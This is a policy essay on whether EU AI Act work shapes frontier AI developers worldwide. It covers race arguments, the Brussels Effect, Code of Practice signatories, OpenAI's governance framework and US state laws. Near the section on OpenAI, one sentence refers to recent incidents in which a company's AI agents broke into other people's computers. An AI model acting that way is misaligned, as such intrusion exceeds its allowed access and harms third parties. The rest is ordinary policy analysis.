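The argument that testing could let another country win the AI race is a good reason to avoid delay only if alignment is easy. If alignment is hard, the winner loses control of what it has built, so its nationality hardly matters and testing is well worth the delay. Most people who go into AI safety do so because they doubt that alignment is easy, so few of them can give this argument full weight. But they can't dismiss the argument if they think there is a decent chance that alignment is easy.

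The evidence that EU rules slow research is thin. A company that finds the rules burdensome can delay its European launch and keep training models in California. ITIF's claim that Western companies are diverting engineers and capital into compliance is plausible, but a commenter on the blog Strange Loop Canon describes compliance work for frontier models, including for the AI Act, as mostly akin to applied research. Some of those engineers may be running tests that a careful developer would want anyway. In *Draghi's report signal a less safety-focused European Union*, a forum thread on Mario Draghi's report about Europe's competitiveness, one commenter guessed that AI safety policy might lower European GDP by 0.2 per cent over ten years. Even if that is right, the loss would fall on Europeans and wouldn't delay American laboratories.

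Leicht points out that if selling a model in Europe requires a company to change how it develops the model, a rule about market access is in effect a rule about development. EU law makes American models safer only if it changes how they are developed, and those changes could also slow development. A rule can improve safety with little delay if it requires a quick test that catches a serious flaw, which is one reason to want competent people writing the rules.

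The claim about sales is the most believable of the four, although ITIF's own account weakens it a little. ITIF says Chinese competitors are expanding aggressively in the markets where American companies face the heaviest regulation. If those markets include Europe, the Chinese models sold there are also subject to the AI Act. ITIF also compares the 83 per cent with a 10 per cent share of the EU's imports of digital services, which probably exaggerates the imbalance because many American companies sell to Europeans through subsidiaries in Ireland.

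Whether an American lead is better depends on how one expects the United States to use it. Nicolas's version assumed that Chinese developers would be less likely to use AGI in line with the values of effective altruists. CERRE's *AI Governance and Geopolitics* (2026), from a Brussels think tank, finds that US federal policy has moved closer to the Chinese model, while California and New York have kept roughly to the earlier approach. Federal policy is still very different from China's, and many Europeans would prefer an American lead without hesitation. But in a mid-2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leicht said that a large enough American lead could leave European countries so unable to refuse Washington anything that it would be hard to call them sovereign. He still favours close cooperation with the United States.

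Someone who gave each of the four premises a 70 per cent chance, and treated them as independent, would give all four together a 24 per cent chance. The slowdown would also have to be long enough for the Americans to lose their lead. The argument is therefore a reason to watch the burden each rule imposes, but a poor reason to write off EU work altogether. Nicolas noted that anyone who accepts the whole argument should turn to the supply of advanced chips. Europe has some power there through ASML, but he doubted that a union so divided and so committed to open trade would ever use it.

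### How policy work could backfire

Explaining AGI to politicians might make them want it. Nicolas raised the concern that, although many officials already know the concept, a better understanding of its implications could lead them to race to build AGI instead of regulating it. In 2022 this was a good reason to be careful about what to tell them. It is a much weaker reason now that, as Takshashila Institution recounts, the United States has a plan for "global dominance" in AI and China wants to integrate it into every industry, so one more briefing in Brussels is unlikely to start a race.

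An AI race could still draw in Europe. The scenario Weiler responded to calls for massive investment in European data centres, and she says it has resonated significantly with people who work on European policy. Leicht complains that safety advocates have hesitated to support such projects for fear of adding another competitor. Their caution seems reasonable here, and an adviser who follows Leicht is more likely to contribute to a race than one who helps the AI Office check safety evaluations.

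The fear of politicisation is better supported. Nicolas warned that once safety becomes a political issue, interested parties pay for research that sways the debate, and companies may play down risks or even release a powerful system to show their confidence. He was thinking of the organised attacks on research into tobacco, the ozone layer and climate change. Leicht reports that safety advocates in the United States now have to defend themselves against the charge that they want to import European rules, and that "European-style" is a damaging label there. He adds that organisations which openly announced plans to constrain the United States from outside have made treaties harder to get.

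If he is right, work in Brussels can lower the chance of a good American law, which would be a serious harm. His evidence is his own reading of the political mood. His job gives that reading some weight, but he doesn't cite any vote that was lost because of the label, and American opponents of regulation would surely have found another way to attack it. The damage also depends on the kind of work. A public campaign to make Europe restrain Silicon Valley invites the charge, while an official reading incident reports in Brussels probably doesn't.

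Researchers who work on EU policy may also help write bad rules that are hard to remove, in which case the durability that Nicolas counted in favour of EU work becomes a liability. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* describes several European bodies and at least one market surveillance authority in every member state, each of which must have in-depth knowledge of subjects ranging from computing to fundamental rights. Such experts are scarce. Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) calls the changes in the Digital Omnibus "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels only bought itself time.

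In *Let Europeans use AI*, Grimm thinks the AI Act's rules for systemic-risk models are worth keeping but that its high-risk rules stop Europeans from using AI well. He fears that growing frustration will lead politicians to cut both, and he criticises safety advocates for keeping quiet about the harm. So far, politicians have postponed the high-risk rules and left the systemic-risk rules alone. If Grimm is right about the danger, a safety researcher in Brussels could protect the systemic-risk rules by helping to loosen the rest of the Act, though most people don't move there to do that.

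Nicolas's remaining worry was that the effort might be wasted. He said nobody could show with certainty that any recommendation from effective altruists had made the AI Act better than it would have been anyway, and that technical research might achieve more for the same money. This objection applies to AI policy work in general, so it gives no reason to prefer US policy over EU policy.

### Elsewhere need not mean Washington

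Leicht wants people in middle powers to stop trying to steer American developers and instead prepare their own countries for AI that others build. They would do this by defending against criminals and terrorists who misuse it and by finding ways to share in the wealth. He regrets that so many talented people who would like to help their home countries end up in US-focused work. He argues that a government that can't regulate the models will have to pay for defences. In the 80,000 Hours interview he also proposed that countries host data centres in return for guaranteed access to the best American models.

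This overlaps with what Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in the UK, recommends when governments have lost interest in safety. Her *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* suggests technologies that reduce the risks from AI, better government monitoring of what AI can do, and preparation for a crisis. But she would also keep arguing for safety and have regulation drafted for when an accident or a startling new capability changes minds. Leicht thinks that people known for pushing such regulation lose their influence on everything else. He would leave it to a few established organisations and have newcomers keep their distance.

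Their shared proposals, such as vaccines and cyber defences, help against people who misuse AI but offer little protection if a developer loses control of a system far more capable than its makers. A European who fears misuse most can accept everything Leicht says about the AI Act and still stay in Europe to work on defences. One who mainly fears loss of control, and agrees with him that Brussels cannot influence the developers, has a much stronger reason to seek work in Washington, despite needing a visa.

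## Whether EU rules change what developers do worldwide

If Leicht is right that the EU can no longer influence how American companies develop frontier AI, a better EU rule on evaluations or security will protect hardly anyone. Most people who disagree with him rely on the de facto Brussels Effect, in which companies apply an EU rule worldwide even though no other government requires it.

The EU can change what a company does worldwide by adopting a rule that is stricter than those elsewhere. This happens if the company decides to stay in Europe and comply, and then decides that offering the European version of its product everywhere is better business than keeping two versions. It doesn't happen if the company leaves Europe, keeps a separate version for Europeans, or was already doing what the rule requires.

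### Bradford's five conditions

The name comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University. In *The Brussels Effect* (Bradford, 2012), she argued that the EU exports its standards without needing international institutions or other countries' cooperation. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (Bradford, 2021), an interview about her later book, she gives five conditions that must all hold for this to happen.

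To influence developers worldwide, a regulator needs a consumer market too large for companies to give up. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022), which forecasts how Bradford's theory would apply to the AI Act, puts the EU at 15 per cent or more of the global AI market. OpenAI's *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe* counts EU countries among the company's top markets for subscribers. A market that size is enough to keep an ordinary software company in Europe, but it may not keep a developer that expects to win an AI race outright. A forum post, *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories*, argues that the winner would gain so much profit and power that giving up European sales would be worth it.

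The regulator also needs the capacity to write competent rules and punish companies that break them. The AI Office has this capacity on paper, since it can demand a model's weights and the Commission can impose fines, but it is less certain that they will use these powers.

Regulatory capacity matters only if the EU also has the political will to adopt strict rules. Siegmann and Anderljung add that an EU rule can change what developers do abroad only if it is stricter than foreign law in at least one respect. California now has a frontier AI law too, so the EU can be credited only with the effects of requirements that go beyond California's.

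The targets of the rule must be unable to move away. Bradford contrasts capital, which can leave a country when regulation becomes a burden, with consumers, who stay where they live. The AI Act applies to a frontier developer with laboratories in California if it sells to customers in Europe. Business customers are a little more mobile. Siegmann and Anderljung thought the Act might affect where companies build new factories, but would seldom make them move existing ones.

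Finally, the product must be costly to split into regional versions. Bradford says this condition does the most analytical work in her theory, and she gives three reasons why splitting can fail:

- Legal: companies cannot complete a global merger in one country and cancel it in another.
- Technical: engineers may be unable to separate the European part of a service from the rest.
- Economic: two versions may be possible but too expensive, because the company loses the savings of scale.

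In an ordinary commercial market, the first four conditions hold reasonably well for frontier models. The fifth holds for only some rules, so whether the AI Act has a Brussels Effect depends on the rule.

### What a company compares

Siegmann and Anderljung reduce the company's choice to two decisions, which can be written as comparisons:

- Stay in the EU if the profit from EU sales is greater than the cost of complying there.
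- Apply the rule worldwide if the extra cost of doing so, including any sales lost elsewhere, is less than the cost of keeping a separate EU version.

The second comparison leaves out what the company has already spent on complying in Europe. Once it has hired an evaluation team and written its procedures, it can use them for American customers without paying for them again. Both comparisons assume that the company will follow the rule, which depends on enforcement.

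Few companies would leave a market as rich as the EU's to avoid the cost of complying with its rules. The Commission estimated that its original proposal would add 6 to 10 per cent to the cost of developing a high-risk system, and a study it had commissioned put the figure as high as 17 per cent. Siegmann and Anderljung cite venture capitalists who put the average AI company's profit margin at 50 to 60 per cent, and suggest that a 10 per cent rise in costs could reduce it to between 40 and 50 per cent. That overstates the drop. At a 50 per cent margin, costs are half of revenue, so raising them by a tenth leaves a margin of 45 per cent. These figures don't apply neatly to frontier developers, some of which lose money, but a company that is losing money has even more reason to keep its paying customers.

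Here is an example with invented numbers. A developer earns €3 billion a year from EU customers before it pays for any EU rules. One rule requires it to protect its model's weights against theft. Another makes it switch off a voice feature. The costs, in millions of euros a year, are:

| | Protecting the weights | Switching off the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Complying in the EU | 200 | 20 |
| Extending the rule worldwide, including lost sales | 10 | 150 |
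| Keeping a separate EU version | 400 | 5 |

The developer stays in Europe because complying with both rules costs far less than the €3 billion it earns there. It protects the weights worldwide because doing so costs only €10 million more, whereas a separate European model would cost €400 million. It switches off the voice feature only in Europe because a regional setting costs €5 million, whereas losing the feature everywhere would cost €150 million. If the developer earned only €150 million in Europe, the security rule would make it leave, and the rule would not make people elsewhere safer.

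A developer can release a model later in Europe than elsewhere, even if it sells the same version everywhere. Suppose the tests that the EU requires before release take two months, and each month of waiting costs the developer €500 million outside Europe. Holding the model back everywhere would cost it €1 billion, so it releases the model in America at once and makes Europeans wait.

### Why training and security are hard to confine to Europe

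Training a frontier model produces one set of weights, which the developer uses to serve customers everywhere. If an EU rule made developers remove certain dangerous biological data before training, a developer that wanted to keep the data for its American customers would have to train a second model, and then test, update and guard both. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking", a split so early in development that the developer has to do nearly everything after it twice. They expected rules that require early forking to be among the most likely to spread. Digital products cost a lot to develop and little to supply to one more customer, so a developer that already has a compliant model can usually offer it elsewhere cheaply.

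Security measures are even harder to limit to Europe. If a developer uses the same weights in Europe and the United States, a thief who copies them from a server in Illinois has also stolen the European model. To protect that model, the developer must protect every copy, much as the merging companies Bradford describes need approval from every major regulator.

Developers can easily confine most product features to the EU. A label on generated images, an age check or a filter that blocks certain requests is usually software around the model, which the developer can turn on or off by the user's country. Siegmann and Anderljung expected that the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot would have only a weak effect abroad, because a disclaimer at the start of a European conversation would satisfy it.

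The duties in Article 55 differ in how much they affect AI outside Europe. An evaluation tests the model itself, so its results apply wherever the model is used, though the developer can still choose not to act on them outside Europe. A mitigation carries over to other countries if the developer trains it into the weights, but may not if it is a filter. To report serious incidents, a company needs to monitor its model for them wherever they start, but it must report them only to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities in the EU. Someone who wants to affect AI outside Europe would therefore do better to work on the security requirements, or on what developers must test for, than on notices to users.

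A developer can also sell Europeans a smaller or older model and keep its best one for other markets. Frontier developers already offer models in several sizes, so this costs much less than training a separate model for Europe. The argument from shared weights also applies only to models that developers sell in Europe, so it doesn't cover a model that a company uses only for its own research in the United States.

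Companies face some pressure to apply a single standard worldwide even when a separate European version would cost little. Bradford says some companies can't risk appearing to look after Europeans better than other customers. Siegmann and Anderljung add that AI companies are unusually exposed to this criticism from journalists and their own staff. For example, an executive would struggle to explain to Americans why only the European model had been tested for whether it could help someone make biological weapons.

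Companies are also more likely to apply EU rules worldwide when they have few competitors. Google and Facebook did so with the EU's code of conduct on online hate speech, and Siegmann and Anderljung suggest that a few large companies can coordinate so that none loses business to the others. Coordination would be harder for frontier AI developers if one major rival stayed out.

### What companies did about the GDPR

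The usual precedent is the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018. *EU's importance for AI governance is conditional on AI trajectories* recounts that Microsoft made its services compliant for users everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung also cite Jeremy Colvin, who found in his 2019 Princeton undergraduate thesis that 58 per cent of popular websites offered Americans both the right to have their data erased and the right to take it to another service, though no US federal law required this.

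The 58 per cent is closer to an upper limit on the share of those sites that offered both rights because of the GDPR than a measure of the Brussels Effect. Some may have let people delete their data before the GDPR. Others may have added the two options in 2019 because of a California privacy law with similar rights, which had passed in 2018 and was due to take effect in January 2020.

These rights are also among the cheaper parts of the GDPR to extend, since a company that has built a deletion tool for Germans spends little more to offer it to Americans. Facebook behaved differently when more was at stake. In April 2018, it announced that about 1.5 billion users in Africa, Asia, Australia and Latin America would no longer have contracts with its Irish company. By changing only its terms of service, it put these users beyond the law's reach just before the law took effect.

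Siegmann and Anderljung found the evidence on innovation weak. In one study, interviews with German start-ups that depended on personal data did not clearly show whether the GDPR had helped or hindered them. Other researchers reported that it favoured large companies by making it harder for new ones to enter the market. This effect matters less for the AI Act's safety duties, which fall on a few developers that can already afford enormous training runs.

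If frontier developers behave as the internet companies did, they will follow the AI Act worldwide where compliance is cheap or cannot be applied in the EU alone, and they will find a way to follow only within the EU the parts that drive customers away.

### How the 2022 forecast has fared

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, three months before the release of ChatGPT. They broke Bradford's conditions into smaller parts and judged how well each type of AI system and each requirement in the Commission's 2021 proposal met them. They also studied earlier EU law on data protection, product liability and product safety. They reasoned carefully by analogy and mostly used words such as "likely" and "perhaps" instead of probabilities.

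They were most confident in their predictions about high-risk systems. They thought companies were likely to follow the rules for AI in medical devices and machinery even outside Europe, and might plausibly do the same with the rules for software that manages workers. They expected little effect outside Europe from the outright bans, or from the rules on credit scoring and government uses, where markets are mostly regional. They thought the requirements most likely to spread were those on risk management, record-keeping, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

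Hardly any of this can be checked yet, because the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules. Uuk notes, for example, that certain users of high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027.

Siegmann and Anderljung's predictions about "foundation models", the broad models now called general-purpose, were rather good. The original proposal didn't class these models as high-risk, but the two researchers saw that lawmakers might add rules for them. They thought some of those rules were likely to spread beyond the EU if complying meant changing how developers train their models. They also described a less direct route, in which developers adapt their models so that their customers' products meet the high-risk rules. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so developers have less reason to do that, and any worldwide effect has to come mainly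 from the rules that lawmakers added for general-purpose models.

They expected a weaker effect on China because the largest Chinese technology companies operated mostly within the country, and those that had expanded abroad already kept separate products for foreign markets. Some also doubted that the effect on the United States would be strong. In June 2022, Alex Engler predicted a limited Brussels Effect in Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact*. Four years later, evidence that might settle the disagreement is only starting to arrive, and it concerns the frontier developers.

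### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta and the leading Chinese developers are not on the list. Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) gave a higher total on 1 August 2025, but every signatory it named is still listed.

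The signatories cover the American industry well for frontier safety, but their signatures are weaker evidence of a Brussels Effect than they look. The Commission promises signatories a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while companies that don't sign must prove compliance with the same law in some other way. A company that wants to sell in Europe therefore has good reason to sign even if it plans to change nothing in America. The signatures show that these companies have decided to stay in Europe and comply there, but they are little evidence of whether the companies will change what they do elsewhere.

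Meta's refusal doesn't prove much either, since the Act's duties apply to it anyway. The Croatian technology site Bug reports in *I Meta prihvaća nova europska pravila za označavanje AI generiranih slika* that Meta has joined a separate EU code on labelling AI-generated content. Meta had begun its own labelling work in February 2024, so joining meant continuing in a direction it had already chosen.

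The same may be true of xAI, which accepted the safety chapter, meant to prevent catastrophes, and declined those on transparency and copyright. If the safety chapter had required expensive changes to xAI's models, it would probably have been the hardest of the three to accept. Either xAI thought it was already close to complying, or it judged that the chapter left it enough room to decide for itself what was adequate.

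In *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act’s GPAI Code of Practice*, Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025) matched the Code's safety and security measures with quotes about existing industry practice, and listed the measures for which they found fewer than three relevant quotes. If a company adopts one of those measures now, EU influence is a more likely explanation than it would be for a company that continues a practice its rivals were describing before the Code took effect. Even that wouldn't be proof, because what companies write can leave out things they do and include things they don't.

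### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI provides the clearest documents. On 28 May 2026, about two months before the Commission gained the power to fine developers, it published a Frontier Governance Framework that describes how it manages catastrophic risks and how its practices fit the EU Code and California's law (OpenAI, 2026).

The same announcement gives a reason to doubt that much has changed. OpenAI says its approach still rests on its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy on severe risks that includes practices beyond what the law requires. OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) dates that policy to 2023, before the EU adopted the Act. The company says it has "strengthened" its approach in line with the EU framework, but the announcement doesn't name a test that OpenAI added or a release that it changed because of the Code. OpenAI says it has done the safety work it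 describes in most detail "for years", including testing before release, publishing system cards (reports on a model's abilities and risks) and inviting outside experts to attack its models.

One promising exception is that OpenAI's new framework covers the same four risks that the Code lists for every developer to assess, including harmful manipulation. Tech Jack Solutions, a compliance blog, notes that other standards for frontier AI independently document the other three. It traces harmful manipulation only to OpenAI's own document, although the Code lists it too. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks tracked in its Preparedness Framework. A closely related risk reappeared a year later in a document about legal duties, which is hard to explain without giving the EU some of the credit.

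How much this matters depends on what OpenAI does with the category. People outside the EU benefit from the European rule if OpenAI's staff run new tests for manipulation on the model that everyone uses, but nobody benefits if they just write a few paragraphs for the AI Office. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the framework makes OpenAI's Irish company responsible for the EU duties and an American one responsible for California's. That resembles what Facebook did with its users' contracts, but it divides only the legal responsibility. To protect EU users differently from everyone else, OpenAI would need a separate model or a separate set of safeguards.

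These are one company's documents, and Anthropic, Google or xAI may have changed more or less. Better evidence may come from the Commission, which Uuk reported in November 2026 had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices after recent incidents. A detailed answer would be more useful than a policy document, but it might not show that EU law caused the changes, because a company whose AI agents have just broken into somebody else's computers has plenty of other reasons to improve its security.

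Checking the answers will be difficult. In the same newsletter, Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and several researchers point out that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and evaluation results. Until someone can verify such claims, the evidence for a Brussels Effect on frontier safety will be mostly self-reported by companies.

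### Models and features that Europeans get late

Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that some developers would launch in other markets first, or avoid Europe. The best-known delays came before the duties for frontier models applied, and had other causes:

- Google opened its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but waited until July to launch it in the EU, after the Irish data protection authority asked for more information about privacy.
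- Apple announced in June 2024 that it would hold back its new AI features in Europe that year, and blamed the Digital Markets Act.
- Meta said a month later that it would not release its next multimodal model in the EU, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its main dispute with regulators at the time was about training on personal data.

None of these companies was avoiding a test for biological weapons. A late launch may also be unrelated to regulation, since companies often introduce products country by country while they add servers or translations. One rough check is whether neighbours outside the EU also have to wait. When OpenAI released its video generator Sora in December 2024, it left out the United Kingdom and Switzerland along with the EU, although the AI Act doesn't apply in either country. It opened Sora to all of them at the end of February 2025. The AI Act therefore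 can't fully explain the delay. Privacy law is a possible explanation, because both countries have rules similar to the GDPR.

OpenAI now describes a policy for some of its most sensitive products that depends more on who the customer is than on the region. It says that since May 2026 it has been working to equip European cyber agencies and operators of critical infrastructure with its most advanced cyber models, while trying to keep the same abilities from criminals. Sharing these models with European governments suggests that OpenAI is not trying to keep its riskiest models away from European regulators.

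Delays are usually evidence against a worldwide effect, because the developer has found a way to treat Europe separately. They also give Europeans limited protection. If a model can help someone make a pathogen, withholding it in Belgium does little good while people in other countries can use it. But waiting costs the developer money, and a company that expects European tests for every new model can avoid the wait by running them before it releases the model anywhere. In the invented example, that would save two months of European profit, or €500 million per release, and the tests would also be finished before Americans got the model.

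## Whether other governments copy EU rules

When companies follow an EU rule only in Europe, people elsewhere don't get the same protection unless their own governments pass similar laws. Companies often do this with online privacy rules. *Global Web, Local Privacy?* (2026) reports that 525 popular websites made about half as many connections to trackers for visitors in Germany and Spain as for visitors outside the EU.

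The de jure Brussels Effect is the spread of EU rules through other countries' laws. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, argues that governments use EU laws as a template because they respect the EU as a regulator. Companies can also cause the effect. *EU Digital Regulation and Guatemala* (2025) predicts that Guatemalan companies that must follow the AI Act to sell in Europe will lobby for the same rules at home, so that local competitors bear the same costs. Frontier developers have less reason to do this, because most of their serious rivals sell in Europe too.

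### How to recognise a copy

Two laws can look alike because one legislature copied the other, or because both used the same source. Shared wording is the strongest evidence of copying, especially if the wording is unusual. A drafter's statement that she relied on a foreign law is also evidence, though politicians sometimes cite foreign laws just to win an argument. Timing can rule out copying but can't prove it. For frontier AI, the main rival explanation is that the EU and the American states both wrote into their rules what AI companies were already doing.

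New York clearly copied another government's AI rules, but they were California's. According to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the text of the state's frontier AI bill, the RAISE Act, with the exact wording of California's SB 53. Legislators then negotiated some stronger provisions back in. Hochul said the result "builds on California's recently adopted framework", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Technology lobbyists had pushed for the change, arguing that state laws should be uniform. Companies did therefore lobby one government to copy another, as the Guatemalan example would lead us to expect, but they wanted a single American standard.

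### What the laws require

Three American state laws and South Korea's AI Basic Act are usually cited as related to the EU's rules on frontier AI. The table compares them with the Code of Practice.

| | Safety plan | Incident reports | Outside check | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Goes to the AI Office | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | Outside evaluators test the model, with two exceptions | August 2025 (fines from August 2026) |
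| California SB 53 | Published | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published | Within 72 hours | Optional, but developers must disclose whether they used one | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | Yearly audit from January 2028 | January 2027 for most duties |
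| South Korea AI Basic Act | Risk review goes to a ministry | Developers of the largest systems must monitor and respond to incidents | Voluntary certification | January 2026 |

The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their risk assessments in a public report on each new model, and regularly send the state a summary of any catastrophic risks from using their models internally.

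New York and Illinois use nearly identical definitions, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The Illinois deadline in the table comes from a summary by Carahsoft, a technology vendor. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives 15 days instead in its comparison of frontier AI rules, *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026).

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) notes that the audit is new in American law. Illinois auditors check whether a developer followed its own framework, so a developer with an undemanding framework could pass easily. Under the Code, by contrast, outsiders test the model itself. According to CSIS, a developer can skip this step if it can't find qualified evaluators or if the model is similar to one already considered safe.

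South Korea's legislature passed its act in December 2024, after the EU adopted the AI Act but before the Code existed. *Burying the Brussels Effect*, an article from CEPA, another Washington think tank, says the Korean act uses the EU's language of "risk" and "transparency" but leaves out the heavy checks before launch. Developers of "high-impact" systems file a risk review with the science ministry. A separate article of the act, the closest Korean counterpart to the EU's systemic-risk rules, requires developers of systems trained with very large amounts of computing power to assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about €21,000, which would matter little to a frontier developer.

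The EU rules also cover more models than the American ones. CSIS cites estimates by the research group Epoch AI that, as of May 2026, three models had used more than 10^26 operations and around fifteen more had used between 10^25 and 10^26. The EU threshold covers all of them, while the state laws cover at most the first three. Developers seldom publish compute figures, so the true counts may be higher.

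### Where the American laws came from

Most of the ideas in California's SB 53 are older than the EU's Code, although the legislature passed the bill in September 2025, two months after the Code came out. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, had put safety protocols, risk assessments and outside audits into an earlier bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in September 2024, before the Code had a first draft. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had publicly supported SB 1047, began chairing one of the Code's working groups shortly after the veto, so some of the influence may well have run from California to Brussels.

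The people behind SB 53 mostly credited American sources. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for legislators, traces the bill to an expert report that Newsom commissioned after his veto. It also quotes supporters who say the duties are minimal compared with what companies already do voluntarily. The law's opening findings similarly describe published safety frameworks as an existing industry practice that not every developer follows well enough. *WHAT THEY ARE SAYING*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, contrasts California, which makes developers publish their plans, with the EU, where they disclose them privately to an agency.

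Most of the features peculiar to the EU rules don't appear in American rules, which is good evidence against copying. The Code requires developers to assess the risk of large-scale manipulation, but none of the state laws does. The American threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, not from the AI Act.

Two details of SB 53 may come from the EU. California's standard deadline for reporting incidents is fifteen days, which is also the longest deadline in the Code, though legislators could easily choose such a round number independently. The definition of a foundation model is stronger evidence. SB 53 defines it as a model that is trained on a broad data set, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". The European Parliament used almost the same words in its June 2023 position on the AI Act, although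 the final Act has a different definition. The Parliament's version resembles a 2021 definition by researchers at Stanford, one of whom, Rishi Bommasani, later helped write the California report and was a vice-chair for the Code. Californian law therefore probably does contain wording from the EU, but that wording only helps define which models the law covers and adds nothing to what developers must do.

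CSIS concludes that the similarities are probably not a Brussels Effect, and calls the process "coevolution". This explanation fits the evidence better than copying does. Between 2023 and 2025, many of the same companies, experts and campaign groups worked on the rules on both sides of the Atlantic, and the same philanthropists funded some of the groups. Laura Caroli, who worked on the CSIS comparison, had helped negotiate the AI Act for the European Parliament, so she had little reason to play down the EU's influence.

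The EU helped the RAISE Act in New York, but only by giving its supporters an argument. In New York State Senate's *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* (2025), the bill's two sponsors pointed out that Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI had just agreed to follow the Code. They said this showed it was absurd to claim that developers could not live with the RAISE Act. The legislature passed the bill in June, before the Code came out, so the Code can't have been its model. The Code may have made the bill easier to defend while Hochul was deciding, but it didn't stop her from asking for the weaker Californian text.

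In Illinois, even the indirect link to EU rules is faint. Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, says legislators largely modelled their act on the laws of California and New York. Governor Newsom had presented California's law, SB 53, as a blueprint for other states in his signing statement, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### Why the GDPR is a poor guide

People who expect governments to copy the AI Act usually have the GDPR in mind. Crum lists California's 2018 consumer privacy law and Brazil's 2020 data protection law among the laws the GDPR inspired. Indian and Japanese officials reportedly asked to visit Brussels to discuss the text with the people who wrote it, which surprised the Commission's staff.

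Those governments had a practical reason to follow the EU. The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data out of Europe, but the Commission can lift most of the restrictions for a country whose own law protects the data well enough. It did so for Japan in 2019 and South Korea in 2021, which made business easier for companies there. The AI Act has no equivalent for frontier developers. A developer from a country with an identical law would still have to satisfy the AI Office, so a government that copies the rules gains only whatever safety they provide.

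AI regulation is also less settled than privacy law was. Crum points out that privacy law had clear precedents from before the internet, whereas governments are still unsure what the risks of AI are and what works against them. He expects governments to try different approaches, watch each other and borrow selectively, and the EU to learn as much from others as they learn from it. Crum made this prediction in August 2025, when there was little to measure, but it fits the exchange between California and Brussels.

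### How far the AI Act has spread

A year later, *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) reviewed the laws, guidance, strategies and draft bills of twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, looking for four things: assessment of systemic risks, evaluation of models, prohibitions and the means to detect breaches, and reporting of serious incidents. The paper coded each relevant provision by what it requires, whom it covers and whether it is binding.

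Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these, but only 22 per cent of all provisions were in binding law. No jurisdiction outside the EU legally required model developers to evaluate their models. The sample includes South Korea, Japan, Brazil and the United Kingdom.

Schwab and colleagues recorded what each government has adopted but did not trace where it came from. Their sample also includes the EU itself, France and Germany, so the totals overstate the number of independent adopters. Even so, the result weakens the case for relying on the de jure effect. Evaluation is one of the main duties in Article 55, and two years after the Act entered into force, none of the other governments they studied had made it compulsory for developers.

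CEPA counted countries instead of provisions and found that few had copied the EU. Peru has AI laws that resemble the EU's, and Canada and Brazil had similar bills, but Canada's lapsed when its parliamentary session ended in January 2025. Norway is adopting the AI Act itself, though as a member of the European Economic Area it takes on most single-market law anyway. The United Kingdom, Australia, New Zealand, Singapore and Japan have chosen lighter approaches. Switzerland looked at the Act and decided on targeted changes to its existing laws.

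Some governments see the EU as an example to avoid. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration had made clear it saw the AI Act as anti-innovation and anti-American. American legislators who want a safety law therefore have good reason not to mention the EU, which makes copying harder to detect. Some state legislators may have borrowed more from EU rules than they admit, but the text of their legislation contains few of the traces that hidden borrowing would leave.

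The EU has also hurt its influence by delaying the high-risk rules just before they were due to apply, because other governments still can't see how they work in practice. Enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models has only just begun. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that in a field that changes this fast, the quality of a law decides whether others take it as a model, but nobody outside Europe has had much chance to judge the quality of the EU's rules yet. CEPA thinks a scandal could still revive interest in them, because a government in a hurry could use a text that is already complete.

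### Whether a state law can do the same work

The American laws show that rules on published safety plans and incident reports don't need to come from the EU. Someone who wants more such laws would do better to improve the text of California's SB 53, which reached New York in less than three months and Illinois in just over nine. SB 53 is also better than the AI Act in one respect, because it plainly covers models that a developer uses only internally, while the reach of the EU's rules over those models is uncertain.

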